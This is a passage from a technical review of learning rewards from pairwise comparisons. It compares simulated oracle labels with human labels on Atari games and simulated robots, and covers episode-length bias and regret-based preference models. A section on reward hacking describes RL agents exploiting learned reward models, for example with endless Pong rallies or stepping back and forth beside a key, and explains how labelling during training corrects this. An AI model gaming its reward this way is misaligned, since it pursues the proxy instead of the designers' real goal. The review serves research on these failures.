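The imitation library is stricter. By default, it raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or its version of Christiano and colleagues' method on a variable-horizon task. Users can turn the check off, and according to the documentation, this is acceptable for studying the bias or testing that the code still runs. The check does not apply to methods that copy an expert's actions one at a time, because they do not add up rewards over an episode and so cannot exploit its length.

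The documentation recommends converting the task to a fixed length, which removes both the leak and the effect of an added constant. Some tasks, such as HalfCheetah, already have a fixed length. For many other MuJoCo robots, the same developers provide fixed-length versions in a companion library called seals.

The designer has to decide what happens after the original end of an episode. In MountainCar, each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top of the hill. Suppose every episode lasts 200 steps. If the steps after arrival give a reward of 0, a car that arrives at step 120 totals −120 and one that never arrives totals −200, so arriving sooner is better, as in the original task. If those steps also give −1, every policy totals −200 and the agent has no reason to reach the top. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who force a fixed length to explain how their choice affects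 which policies are best.

Fixed lengths can also waste experience. A robot that falls at step 50 of a 1,000-step episode and can't get up spends the other 950 steps on the ground. Clips drawn at random from that episode will mostly show the robot lying still, and the rater will learn little by comparing them.

The Atari tutorial for the imitation library, *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, avoids this by resetting the game of Asteroids automatically whenever it ends and stopping the episode after a set number of steps. The tutorial uses 100 steps so that it runs quickly, and recommends a much longer limit for real training. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues did, except that the tutorial's code sets no penalty for a reset.

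Without a penalty, the agent loses only time and its position when it starts again. In some games that loss is enough to teach caution, for example when the high-scoring stages come late. In Seaquest, removing the penalty would make matters worse, since even with a small one the agent failed to bring the submarine up. The labels would also not distinguish a clip containing a death from an uneventful one with the same score.

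Such ties may be common when clips are short. The tutorial's clips last ten steps, and imitation prints the uncertainty of the simulated labels in each round. These figures imply that 14 of the 15 pairs had equal totals and the other differed by one point. This is a small sample from an untrained agent, but a penalty for dying would have given the oracle another basis for comparing the clips.

### A recent example

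Some recent work still uses fixed episode lengths. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that learns from both comparisons and demonstrations. It treats a good demonstration as better than anything the agent has done, and a bad one as worse. The researchers simulated all the feedback from the true reward and tested the method on HalfCheetah, Ant, Lunar Lander and Cliff Walking. They required a finite horizon to avoid complications in learning from the feedback, so they modified some of the tasks to have one.

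Lunar Lander was presumably one of these. The agent must set a spacecraft down gently on a landing pad, and in the standard version the episode ends when the craft crashes or comes to rest. The paper does not spell out the complications, but one is that a reward model can rank recordings correctly by length alone. Suppose a demonstration lands in 250 steps, while the agent hovers for 1,000. A reward model that predicts −1 at every step gives them totals of −250 and −1,000, so it ranks the demonstration higher, as the feedback requires. But an agent trained on it would get the highest predicted reward by crashing as soon as possible. If both recordings last 1,000 steps, this reward model gives them equal totals, so its ranking has to depend on some other difference between them.

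Cliff Walking already includes a penalty and a restart. The agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff to reach a goal. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the edge, which also sends it back to the start without ending the episode. Brown and colleagues removed outliers from their analysis of this task because some agents had walked off the cliff many times before learning not to, and their huge negative totals would have distorted the averages.

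The size of the penalty matters much less here than in Seaquest. A fall always takes the agent back to the start, so falling would lose time even with no penalty. The best route is the same for a penalty of 1, 100 or 1,000, and the agent can find it from labels that show only that falling is bad.

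## Results with simulated labels on Atari and simulated robots

In the earliest deep learning experiments on simulated robots, a few hundred oracle labels trained an agent almost as well as the true reward did. Christiano and colleagues tried 350, 700 and 1,400 labels on their eight MuJoCo tasks, which cover five moving robots (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant), a reaching arm, and a single and a double pendulum. A quarter of the labels were comparisons between clips of the untrained agent, and the rest were collected as the agent learned.

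With 700 oracle labels, agents nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, but their training was less stable and varied more between runs. Each label compares two 1.5-second clips, so the 700 labels covered about 35 minutes of behaviour.

With 1,400 labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, even though the program computed every label from that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, meaning that it gives the agent credit earlier. For example, Hopper might crouch for a few steps before it jumps forward. The true reward for the crouch is low because the robot is barely moving. But the crouch appears mostly in clips that also contain the jump, and those clips tend to win their comparisons, so the reward model learns to reward the crouch too. The agent then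 gets credit as soon as it crouches and doesn't have to find out by trial and error that a jump can follow.

### Seven Atari games

Atari required several times as many labels as the robot tasks, and the results depended heavily on the game. The 2017 paper refers to Atari budgets of 3,300 and 5,500 labels, except in one sentence that gives 350, 700 and 1,400, which appears to repeat the robot figures by mistake.

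In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels were enough to match true-reward training or come close. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents eventually approached that level but learned more slowly. They never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout, though they improved a great deal and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders. In Enduro, the agent learned almost nothing from simulated labels. Passing another car takes a series of well-timed actions that random play rarely produces, so the learning algorithm struggled even with the true reward.

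Ibarz and colleagues later set the 2017 scores beside those of their own agent, trained without demonstrations:

| Game | 2017 agent, 3,300 labels | 2017 agent, 5,500 labels | 2018 agent, 3,400 labels | 2018 agent, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
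| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Christiano and colleagues mention a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels", which presumably took more than 5,500.

More labels did not consistently improve scores. They more than doubled the 2017 agent's score in Qbert, but the 2018 agent scored lower in both Qbert and BeamRider with twice as many labels. Each score comes from three runs, so some of these drops are probably due to chance. Pong was already solved with the smaller label budget, so its scores don't help distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

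### Nine games, with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no recordings of human play, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, an agent has to explore a long way before it earns any reward. All agents trained for 50 million steps, with budgets of 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 labels. One group learned from labels alone, another from labels and demonstrations, and a third from both plus the automatic labels that mark human clips as better than the agent's early ones. The baseline agent only imitated the demonstrations.

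Agents trained on labels alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Hero, extra labels made no difference unless the agent also had demonstrations. An oracle can only compare clips of what the agent does, so if no clip contains a reward, every comparison is a tie. Demonstrations lead the agent to parts of the game where some clips do contain rewards. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set.

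The researchers compared labels and demonstrations by converting both into hours of human time, at 750 labels an hour. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Because the labels came from an oracle, these hours are an estimate that assumes human labels would have worked equally well.

Agents with both kinds of feedback also beat the imitation baseline in every game except Private Eye, and in six of the nine games they did so at every budget. In Private Eye, adding oracle labels made play much worse unless the automatic labels were also used. The expert played Enduro poorly, and agents did better in that game without the demonstrations. In Breakout, agents reach high scores by digging a tunnel through the bricks and bouncing the ball along the top of the wall. The expert never did this, so automatic labels that favoured the expert's clips lowered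 the agent's score.

The next table compares two groups of agents that used the same learning algorithm and demonstrations. One group was trained on the learned reward, with 6,800 labels plus automatic labels, and the other received the true reward. The last column gives the human expert's average.

| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
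| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The learned reward did better in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. The shortfall ranged from about a fifth of the score in BeamRider to nearly all of it in Seaquest, where the hidden episode ends contributed to the shortfall.

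Ibarz and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair. The labels cover at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.7%, while the other agent gets the true reward at every step. They suggest that a fair comparison would give the other agent the true reward on only 1% of steps. They say it would then do very badly, but they report no results. I doubt that this would be fair either, because that agent would have no model to estimate the reward on the other 99% of steps. A better comparison would be with a reward model fitted to the true total reward of each labelled clip, which Christiano and colleagues had tried on Atari with mixed results.

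The score of 52,000 on Private Eye is poor evidence that the reward model learned the game's scoring from the oracle's comparisons. The automatic labels train the reward model to favour play that resembles the expert's, and this expert averaged 72,415. Oracle labels without the automatic ones made play worse in this game, so the result shows the value of building imitation into the reward.

### Telling a bad reward model from a weak agent

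When the true reward is known, researchers can check whether an agent plays badly because its reward model is wrong or because it failed to maximise a good one.

One check compares the reward model's loss with the minimum that ties allow, but the ratio of the two can mislead. If 90% of the labels in a game with rare rewards are ties, the minimum loss is 0.62. A model that has learned nothing and gives every clip the same total has a loss of 0.69, only 11% above the minimum. In a game where 10% of labels are ties, the minimum is 0.07, so a model with a loss of 0.30 has more than four times the minimum loss even though it has learned a lot. Enduro fits the second case, since it had the worst ratio of Ibarz and colleagues' nine games but its agent played well.

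The other check compares the true and predicted rewards directly. Ibarz and colleagues took an agent and its reward model from a successful run, stopped training both and let the agent play. They added up each reward over stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and plotted one total against the other, then did the same for stretches of 1,000 steps. If the model is right, the points lie on a straight line. The line's slope and intercept don't matter, because comparisons don't determine the reward's scale or any constant added to it.

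In most games, the rewards from the model trained on oracle labels matched the score reasonably well, and did so better over 1,000 steps than over 25. In Qbert, the model could even distinguish an agent that covered one tile in a single clip from one that covered two. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that a badly fitted reward model is not the main reason for low scores in most games.

Enduro illustrates the other cause. The 2018 agent learned to play it and the 2017 agent did not, although their reward networks were nearly the same. The 2017 agent's learning algorithm had also struggled with the true reward, so its failure is weak evidence about the labels. Training an agent on the true reward is therefore a useful control. If that agent also fails, it makes sense to check other causes before the reward model.

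A straight line on the plot shows only that the learned reward tracks the true reward in situations that this agent reaches, and the researchers chose the most successful run for the plots. In Hero, the two rewards line up well over 1,000 steps, but the agent scored only a third as much as the one trained on the true reward. Its reward model may be accurate for the part of the game that it plays and wrong about later parts, which the plot doesn't cover because the agent never reaches them.

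Researchers still compare learned rewards with true ones. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the two against each other for a robot arm opening a door, and the model whose predictions correlated better with the true reward also produced the better policy. But in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, the correlation was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed.

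### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward model's score while the true reward falls or stays low. Christiano and colleagues saw it in Pong when they gathered all the labels at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The early clips probably explain this. An untrained Pong agent misses nearly every ball, so its clips show lost points and uneventful play. A reward model trained on them can learn that missing the ball is bad, but it has almost no examples of winning a point, so an endless rally looks like the best possible outcome. When labelling continues, the improving agent sometimes wins a point, and the oracle prefers those clips to clips of a rally.

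Ibarz and colleagues then tested whether agents would do better with a finished reward model. For each of the nine games, they took the reward model from the best run with 6,800 labels, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though its reward was good from the first step and no longer changed. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the total reward predicted by the model kept rising while the game score collapsed.

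These agents had found loopholes, which Ibarz and colleagues trace partly to the timing of the predicted rewards. The labels show which clip is better but not which moment made it better, so a model's predicted total can be right over 1,000 steps but wrong over 25. Suppose that picking up a key earns 100 points, and the model predicts part of this reward a few steps early, when the agent stands next to the key. The totals are correct for an agent that always goes on to pick up the key. But another agent can step towards the key and back for the rest of the game, collecting the early part of the reward each time. Rewarding Hopper's crouch could fail in the same way if the robot learned to crouch without jumping.

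Labels gathered during training close such loopholes because the agent has to use a loophole to gain reward from it. Once the agent spends much of its play stepping back and forth beside the key, many of the randomly chosen clips show it doing so. These clips earn no points, so the oracle prefers any clip that does. The next refitting lowers the predicted reward beside the key, and the agent no longer gains by stepping back and forth there. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples that someone has built to fool it, although here the agent finds the examples.

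The repair takes time. Even with labelling switched on, game scores dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. The falling label rate should also slow the repair. The schedule supplies about 36 labels per round of 100,000 steps in the first tenth of training but only about 5 in the last tenth. If a late loophole takes up 30% of the agent's play, about three of the ten clips labelled in that round will show it. Earlier labels are unlikely to contradict the new ones, since the agent wasn't using the loophole then, but a few examples among thousands may take many rounds to have an effect.

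Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and take this as a sign that labelling during training prevents it in Atari. The frozen models came from earlier runs with such labelling, which had closed the loopholes that the first agent used but left others for a new agent to find. A reward model that works for the agent it was trained alongside is therefore not necessarily safe to use for training another.

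The repair also depends on where the labels come from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a similar test, in which researchers froze a reward model after an initial phase and let the agent keep training on it. The model had learned from the rewards the agent observed, apparently without any comparisons. Freezing worked where the early data had already captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor task, where the data had not, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. Updating the model would not have helped, because the observed reward included a bonus for hacking and the model would have learned to predict it. Ibarz and colleagues' oracle used the true score, so its corrections were always in the right direction.

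An agent can exploit even the true reward. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the proposed method earned the highest return on a door-opening task but had a relatively low success rate. The task's reward included credit for partial progress, which the agent could apparently collect without opening the door. Atari results do not reveal this kind of exploitation, because the game score is used both to generate the labels and to measure performance.

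### The tests in use now

Most recent work on learning from comparisons uses simulated robots. Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and it records success separately from reward. The DeepMind Control Suite includes simulated walking robots. D4RL is a collection of recorded behaviour, much of it from MuJoCo robots such as Hopper and Walker. It is used for offline training, in which the agent learns from the recordings without acting in the environment. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses six D4RL locomotion data sets, two mazes for a four-legged robot and five Meta-World tasks, and some of its labels come from people. *PAWS* (2026) uses ten Meta-World tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

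The tests have changed more than the method of fitting the reward model has. *SENIOR* (2025) changes how the program selects clips and how the agent explores, but it still fits its reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula and cross-entropy loss used in 2017.

Studies have come to use fewer labels, at least in offline learning. Luu and colleagues used 10 labelled pairs of clips per task. Their method, VOTP, passes each clip through a neural network trained on videos of people, matches unlabelled clips to similar labelled ones and infers the missing labels from the matches. They compared it with a reward model fitted to the 10 labels alone and with one fitted to simulated labels for all the pairs, 10,000 on D4RL and 50,000 on Meta-World. The table gives average results over five runs per task. The locomotion row leaves out one Hopper data set, for which the researchers used human labels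 because simulated ones did not work even in large numbers.

| | True reward | Simulated labels for all pairs | 10 labels | 10 labels and VOTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, three data sets (normalised score) | 96 | 93 | 75 | 93 |
| Meta-World, four tasks (% success) | 71 | 73 | 31 | 68 |

The paper reports an average of 80.1 for fully labelled Meta-World, but its four individual results average 73. With the corrected average, the learned reward's lead over the true reward is within the noise. Without inferred labels, the reward model needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on D4RL and about 1,000 on Meta-World.

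These budgets aren't comparable with the 700 labels of 2017. Christiano and colleagues' agents had to discover how to walk, and new labels were needed as their behaviour changed. An offline agent starts with recordings that already contain reasonable behaviour. Offline training also uses a frozen reward model, the arrangement that failed in three Atari games. It is less risky here because Luu and colleagues' learning algorithm stays close to actions in the recordings, which gives the agent little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model.

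Agents that explore for themselves still need many labels. On Meta-World's button-pressing task, the usual schedule for PEBBLE supplies 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 labels in 500,000 steps. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% when Cao and colleagues cut this to 5 labels at a time, or 500 in total, and also when they supplied 50 labels every 20,000 steps. Their method, which adds a learned correction to a guessed reward, stayed at 85% or more when the guess was a simple formula or code from a language model.

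Wrong labels reduced performance more than missing ones. MRN, another existing method, succeeded in 16% of trials on the same task when 10% of the oracle's labels were reversed, and in 2% when 15% were reversed. Adding a correction to a formula raised these success rates to 99% and 46%.

Cao and colleagues also moved policies trained on simulated labels from a simulator to a real robot arm, with no further training. When the arm had to push a block, PEBBLE's policy succeeded in 90% of trials and theirs in 95%. When it had to pick the block up and carry it to a target, PEBBLE's policy never succeeded, while theirs succeeded in 95% of trials. Formulas generated the labels from exact positions in the simulator. On the real arm, cameras and a printed marker on the block supplied its position.

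Scores from different papers can be hard to compare even when the tasks have the same names. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that numerous undocumented changes to Meta-World since its release prevent fair comparisons, and they released a version that can reproduce the old results. DPPO, a method that learns a policy from labels without a reward model, opened the drawer in 59% of trials with 10 labels in Luu and colleagues' tests, but in 13% of trials in *PAWS*, apparently with 500 labels. More labels should not make a method that much worse, so the gap probably comes from differences in the recordings or the settings.

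Atari games are still widely used elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) uses 12 games, including six of the seven from 2017, to test a way of storing an agent's experience. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers 52 Atari environments. In *AtariBench* (2026), models that process both images and text play the games and receive feedback in words when they score or lose a life.

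None of these three learns a reward from comparisons, and the recent preference-learning work described above uses robots. Brown and colleagues list video games among the tests they leave for future work. The imitation library still has its Atari tutorial, and other groups may be running Atari experiments of this kind, but Atari no longer seems to be the usual test for this method. This is probably because robot tasks give a reward at nearly every step, so few comparisons end in ties, and because an agent that reads joint positions trains much faster than one that learns from images.

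## How simulated labels compare with human judgements

Researchers can test how well an oracle stands in for people by running the same experiment twice and changing only who gives the labels. Christiano and colleagues did this on their robot tasks and Atari games, and Ibarz and colleagues did it on nine games. In both studies, agents trained on the oracle's labels usually scored at least as well as those trained on human labels.

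These comparisons use the true reward to evaluate agents, which favours the oracle because it computes its labels from that same reward. A person who wants something slightly different from a high score will look like a poor rater even if the agent learns exactly what that person asked for.

### Robots: half as efficient, equal, or better

On the robot tasks, people gave 700 labels per task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the human labels were between half as efficient as the oracle's and equally efficient, depending on the task. If they were half as efficient, people would need to give another 700 labels, about 40 minutes' work, to match 700 from the oracle.

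Human labels did significantly better than simulated ones on Ant, the four-legged robot. Raters had written instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright, then one whose centre was higher, and to use speed to the right only to break ties. The true reward also contains a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the agent less. The human advantage seems to come from these instructions, so an oracle programmed with the same rules might have done just as well.

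The instructions departed from the true reward on other tasks too. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. Under the instructions, a clip in which the arm is near the target for a while and then far away is worse than one in which it stays at a medium distance. If the true reward falls in proportion to distance, the two clips have the same total and the oracle rates them equal. For the pendulum, the instructions warned raters to expect many "can't tell" answers because the pendulum would be off the side of the screen. The oracle has access to the pendulum's position even when it is off screen.

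The human results are less certain than the oracle results because each comes from a single run. On Reacher and Cheetah, the rater was one of the authors, who knew the tasks and the algorithm, so those two results show little about ordinary raters.

### Seven Atari games

People gave 5,500 labels per game on Atari. In most games, their labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, 5,500 oracle labels, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels (40% fewer).

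That figure gives only a rough exchange rate between human and simulated labels. In BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro and Pong, agents with 3,300 oracle labels got the same rounded scores as agents with 5,500, so a score that matches the smaller budget also matches the larger one. Of the six games with published scores, only Qbert and Seaquest have different scores for the two budgets.

In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. A clip lasts 1.7 seconds, enough for only a few hops.

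In Enduro, by contrast, human labels worked better than the oracle's. The agent learned almost nothing from the oracle's labels, but human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The agent trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the true reward. The instructions for Enduro mentioned only passing cars and avoiding being passed, so the raters seem to have chosen to credit partial progress themselves.

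Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons why human labels did slightly worse elsewhere. Contractors make mistakes, those working on the same run may disagree, and they work at an uneven pace, which can bunch the labels around a narrow range of behaviour. The uneven pace is unrelated to human judgement, because an oracle that answered in bursts would have the same problem.

### Nine games with demonstrations

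Ibarz and colleagues gave human labels only to agents that also had demonstrations, with budgets of 3,400 and 6,800 labels. Human labels did better than simulated ones in BeamRider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same in the other games. In Pong, agents needed very few simulated labels, but with human labels their score improved significantly when the budget doubled.

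This time the failures did not include Qbert. These agents began by imitating an expert, so the raters did not have to teach them the game from random play. The reward model trained on human labels still missed fine distinctions within a clip that the model trained on the oracle's labels had learned, but over 1,000 steps its predictions followed the score well. Hero showed a similar pattern.

The oracle also labelled clips more often than the contractors did. It labelled them after every round of 100,000 agent steps, while the contractors did so about every six hours, or once in 12 rounds. With human labels, an agent could therefore exploit a loophole in the reward model for more than a million steps before a new label corrected it. A full run of 500 rounds at this pace takes about ten days, which may be why the researchers had only one human-labelled run per game when they examined the reward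 models.

Each game compares one human-labelled run with three oracle runs, so chance alone would make human labels look worse in some games. If human and oracle labels were equally good, the human-labelled run would finish below all three oracle runs a quarter of the time, or in about two games out of nine. Breakout scores vary especially widely because they depend on whether the agent discovers how to tunnel behind the wall.

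The reward models trained on human labels also failed to follow the game score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The comparison slightly favoured the oracle, whose reward models came from the best of three runs and had also learned from automatic labels that favour the expert's play. But the human-trained model had the same disadvantages in Enduro and still followed the score closely, so they probably don't explain the failures in the other three games.

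### How much do mistakes explain?

Ibarz and colleagues report that 5% to 10% of the labels in their human experiments were mistakes. To measure the effect of errors alone, they made the oracle mislabel pairs at various rates, using the same demonstrations and label budget as the human experiments.

Error rates of 5 to 10% made little difference in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes can therefore explain part of the human result in that game, but they explain little of the results in Breakout and Pong, where the rater's goals are the more likely cause.

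A hypothetical example shows why a game with rare rewards might be so sensitive to wrong answers. Suppose that only 5% of 6,800 pairs contain any points, the rest are ties, and a person judges 10% of each kind wrongly. A wrong answer on a tie is a preference for one side. The person then gives 306 correct preferences and 646 false ones on tied pairs. If 90% of the pairs contained a real difference, the same error rate would give about 5,500 correct preferences and 680 wrong ones.

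Ibarz and colleagues do not explain how they identified mistakes. If they counted every label that contradicted the game score, their 5 to 10% error rate would include deliberate choices, such as penalizing a death that costs no points, and the rate of accidental errors would be lower.

The rate of disagreement also varies greatly between data sets. In the two robot-hand data sets described in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, more than half of the human labels contradict the true reward, probably because some raters judged by something the reward formula does not measure.

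### What counts as a death

Deaths are the clearest case of people and oracles judging by different rules. Christiano and colleagues asked their Atari raters to play each game for five minutes before labelling. For BeamRider, Qbert, Space Invaders and Seaquest, their guide described the usual ways of dying as "very bad". Any clip that showed the agent dying, or might contain even one frame of it, was "definitely bad". Raters were to treat a clip that began with the agent already dead as average play, and to ignore how many lives the agent had left.

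The oracle has a penalty for the end of a game. If that penalty applies only once per game, as it apparently did for Ibarz and colleagues, the two kinds of rater treat the same clips differently:

| What the clip shows | Human rater following the guide | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses a life and the game goes on | Definitely bad | No penalty |
| The agent loses its last life and the game restarts | Definitely bad | Penalty |
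| The agent was dead before the clip began | Average play | Whatever points the clip contains, usually none |

In a game with several lives, people will mark down many more clips than the oracle does. They may also prefer a clip of a dead agent to one of a living agent playing badly, since average play is better than poor play. The oracle would label the two clips equal if no points were scored in either.

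In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to cross rooms full of traps. The game's score does not penalize deaths, but the human annotator did, and the agent became passive. Nearly all short clips from this game contain no points, so a death is often the only obvious difference between two of them. Many of the labels would therefore train the agent to stay alive, which it can do by standing still, and very few would train it to do anything else.

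Ibarz and colleagues report that the submarine in Seaquest failed to surface with human labels too, even though the human rule was stricter. Human labels, like the oracle's, do not record how much worse a death is.

### Hitting the ball and heading the right way

In Pong and Breakout, the human annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

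The instructions may partly explain why raters emphasised hitting the ball. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors the same kind of instructions as Christiano and colleagues, whose Breakout guide begins with hitting the ball and then moves on to breaking blocks. The Pong guide, however, covers only getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and keeping it from passing one's own, so the raters must have come to emphasise hitting on their own in that game.

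Rewarding a good hit before the agent scores a point is an example of reward shaping. In games where rewards are rare, one might expect shaping to be the main advantage of human labels. Ibarz and colleagues looked at the labels and found that the annotator did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But this led to what they call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. They cite earlier work by MacGlashan and colleagues, who argued that people are bad at shaping rewards.

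Human shaping can also work, as it did in Ant and Enduro, and Ibarz and colleagues think it probably explains the good result in BeamRider. Whether shaping helps may depend on whether the agent can keep collecting the credit without making progress. In Ant, the agent has to stay upright to walk anyway. But an explorer that earns credit for heading towards a door can turn back and approach the door again, much as agents with frozen reward models learned to exploit badly timed rewards.

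### Do people judge by regret?

The raters who rewarded the Enduro agent for closing in on a car were judging partly by what would happen next. If people often do this, the usual assumption that they compare clips by the total reward within each one is wrong, even when they share the designer's goals. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones.

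Two clips of a car near a brick wall show how labels based on total reward can differ from human judgements. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the second, the car avoids a crash and is only scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the crash in the first is not counted. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

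To test the idea on people, Knox and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They used the delivery task, in which a van on a ten-by-ten grid has to reach its destination without hitting a sheep. Each move lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin added 1 point to a move, and a roadblock subtracted 1.

The researchers collected the labels as follows:

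1. Each worker learned the rules from instructions that gave every reward as a sum of money and described the goal as the best financial result.
2. Between instructions, the worker drove the van on small practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and then twice on the actual map.
3. The worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".
4. The researchers tested the worker's understanding and removed the data of anyone who scored poorly or who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one.

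This left 1,812 labels from 50 people. The workers had been taught the true reward, so the study tests how people turn a known goal into preferences between clips. It largely leaves out the problem of raters with different goals.

#### Predicting the labels

Because the delivery task involves no chance, the difference in regret between two clips is the difference in the points they earn plus the difference in how much each clip improves the van's prospects, meaning the most points the van could still earn from its current position. If people compare only points, prospects should not affect their judgements once the difference in points is fixed.

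Knox and colleagues checked this on pairs of clips whose scores differed by exactly 1 point, and again on pairs that differed by 2. In both sets, people tended to choose the clip that improved the van's prospects more. The rank correlations were about 0.3, which is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance.

They then compared how well each account predicted labels that it had not been fitted to. They used the same cross-entropy loss that trains reward models, and adjusted the scale of the reward separately for each account:

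| Prediction based on | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward within the clip | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is the loss converted back into a probability. Regret does better, but neither account predicts individual answers well. This is partly because a "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under either account.

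#### The policies that resulted

A small improvement in prediction matters only if it leads to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues randomly divided the labels into equal parts, fitted a reward to each part under each account, and computed the best policy for that reward. With about 180 or more labels per part, both accounts always gave a near-optimal policy, although the regret policies nearly always scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 labels per part, the regret account gave a near-optimal policy more often. Its advantage was statistically significant for most of the sizes they tested, but not for the smallest.

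The selection of pairs, if anything, favoured the rival account, because the researchers had added the second round of labels only to help it.

The reward in this task was a weighted sum of only six features, and the grid was small enough for a program to calculate the best policy exactly. The experiment therefore does not show how much using regret would help a neural network learning a reward from screen images. The choice between the two kinds of label may also matter less on simulated robots, where they rarely differ.

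#### Can raters recognise good decisions?

Regret is hard to judge because raters must compare decisions with the best possible ones, which they may not know. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes people can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour, and that this will be less true of raters with little expertise. They note that methods for learning from demonstrations often make a similar assumption, that people can perform a task nearly optimally.

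Their experiment also gives a partial answer. They designed the delivery task so that bad behaviour is easy to spot but the best route from most positions is hard to work out. The workers must sometimes have misjudged the best route, but regret still predicted their labels better than total reward did. To prefer the car that escapes the wall, a rater needs only a rough idea of which situation is more promising.

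This answer is weaker for tasks that raters do not understand. A chess novice may prefer a clip in which a player captures the queen but is then checkmated. A learning algorithm that assumes the novice judges by regret will treat the capture as a good decision and fit a reward function to match, which makes the novice's ignorance of chess part of the learned goal.

Regret also assumes that people judge a decision by its quality rather than its outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a poor decision with a good outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the design of the labelling screen influence which they use. The delivery task could not test this because nothing in it depends on chance. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw in the clip, which may also have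 moved the raters' answers closer to total reward.

The regret account also has a practical drawback. To fit a reward under it, a program has to estimate the best possible behaviour for each reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues reduced this work by reusing calculations from a set of policies prepared in advance, but choosing that set may be difficult in complex tasks. They reply that learning rewards from demonstrations began with the same burden, and that researchers have since made great progress in reducing it.

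### Human labels in offline learning

More recent evidence comes from Luu and colleagues, whose method VOTP spreads the information in 10 labels over thousands of unlabelled pairs. They repeated seven of their experiments with human labels. For the walking robots, they used a public collection by Kim, Park and colleagues, the researchers behind *Preference Transformer* (2023), which has at most 500 labels per data set. For the Meta-World arm, they asked four people who did not work in robotics. The results average five runs:

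| Data set | Simulated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

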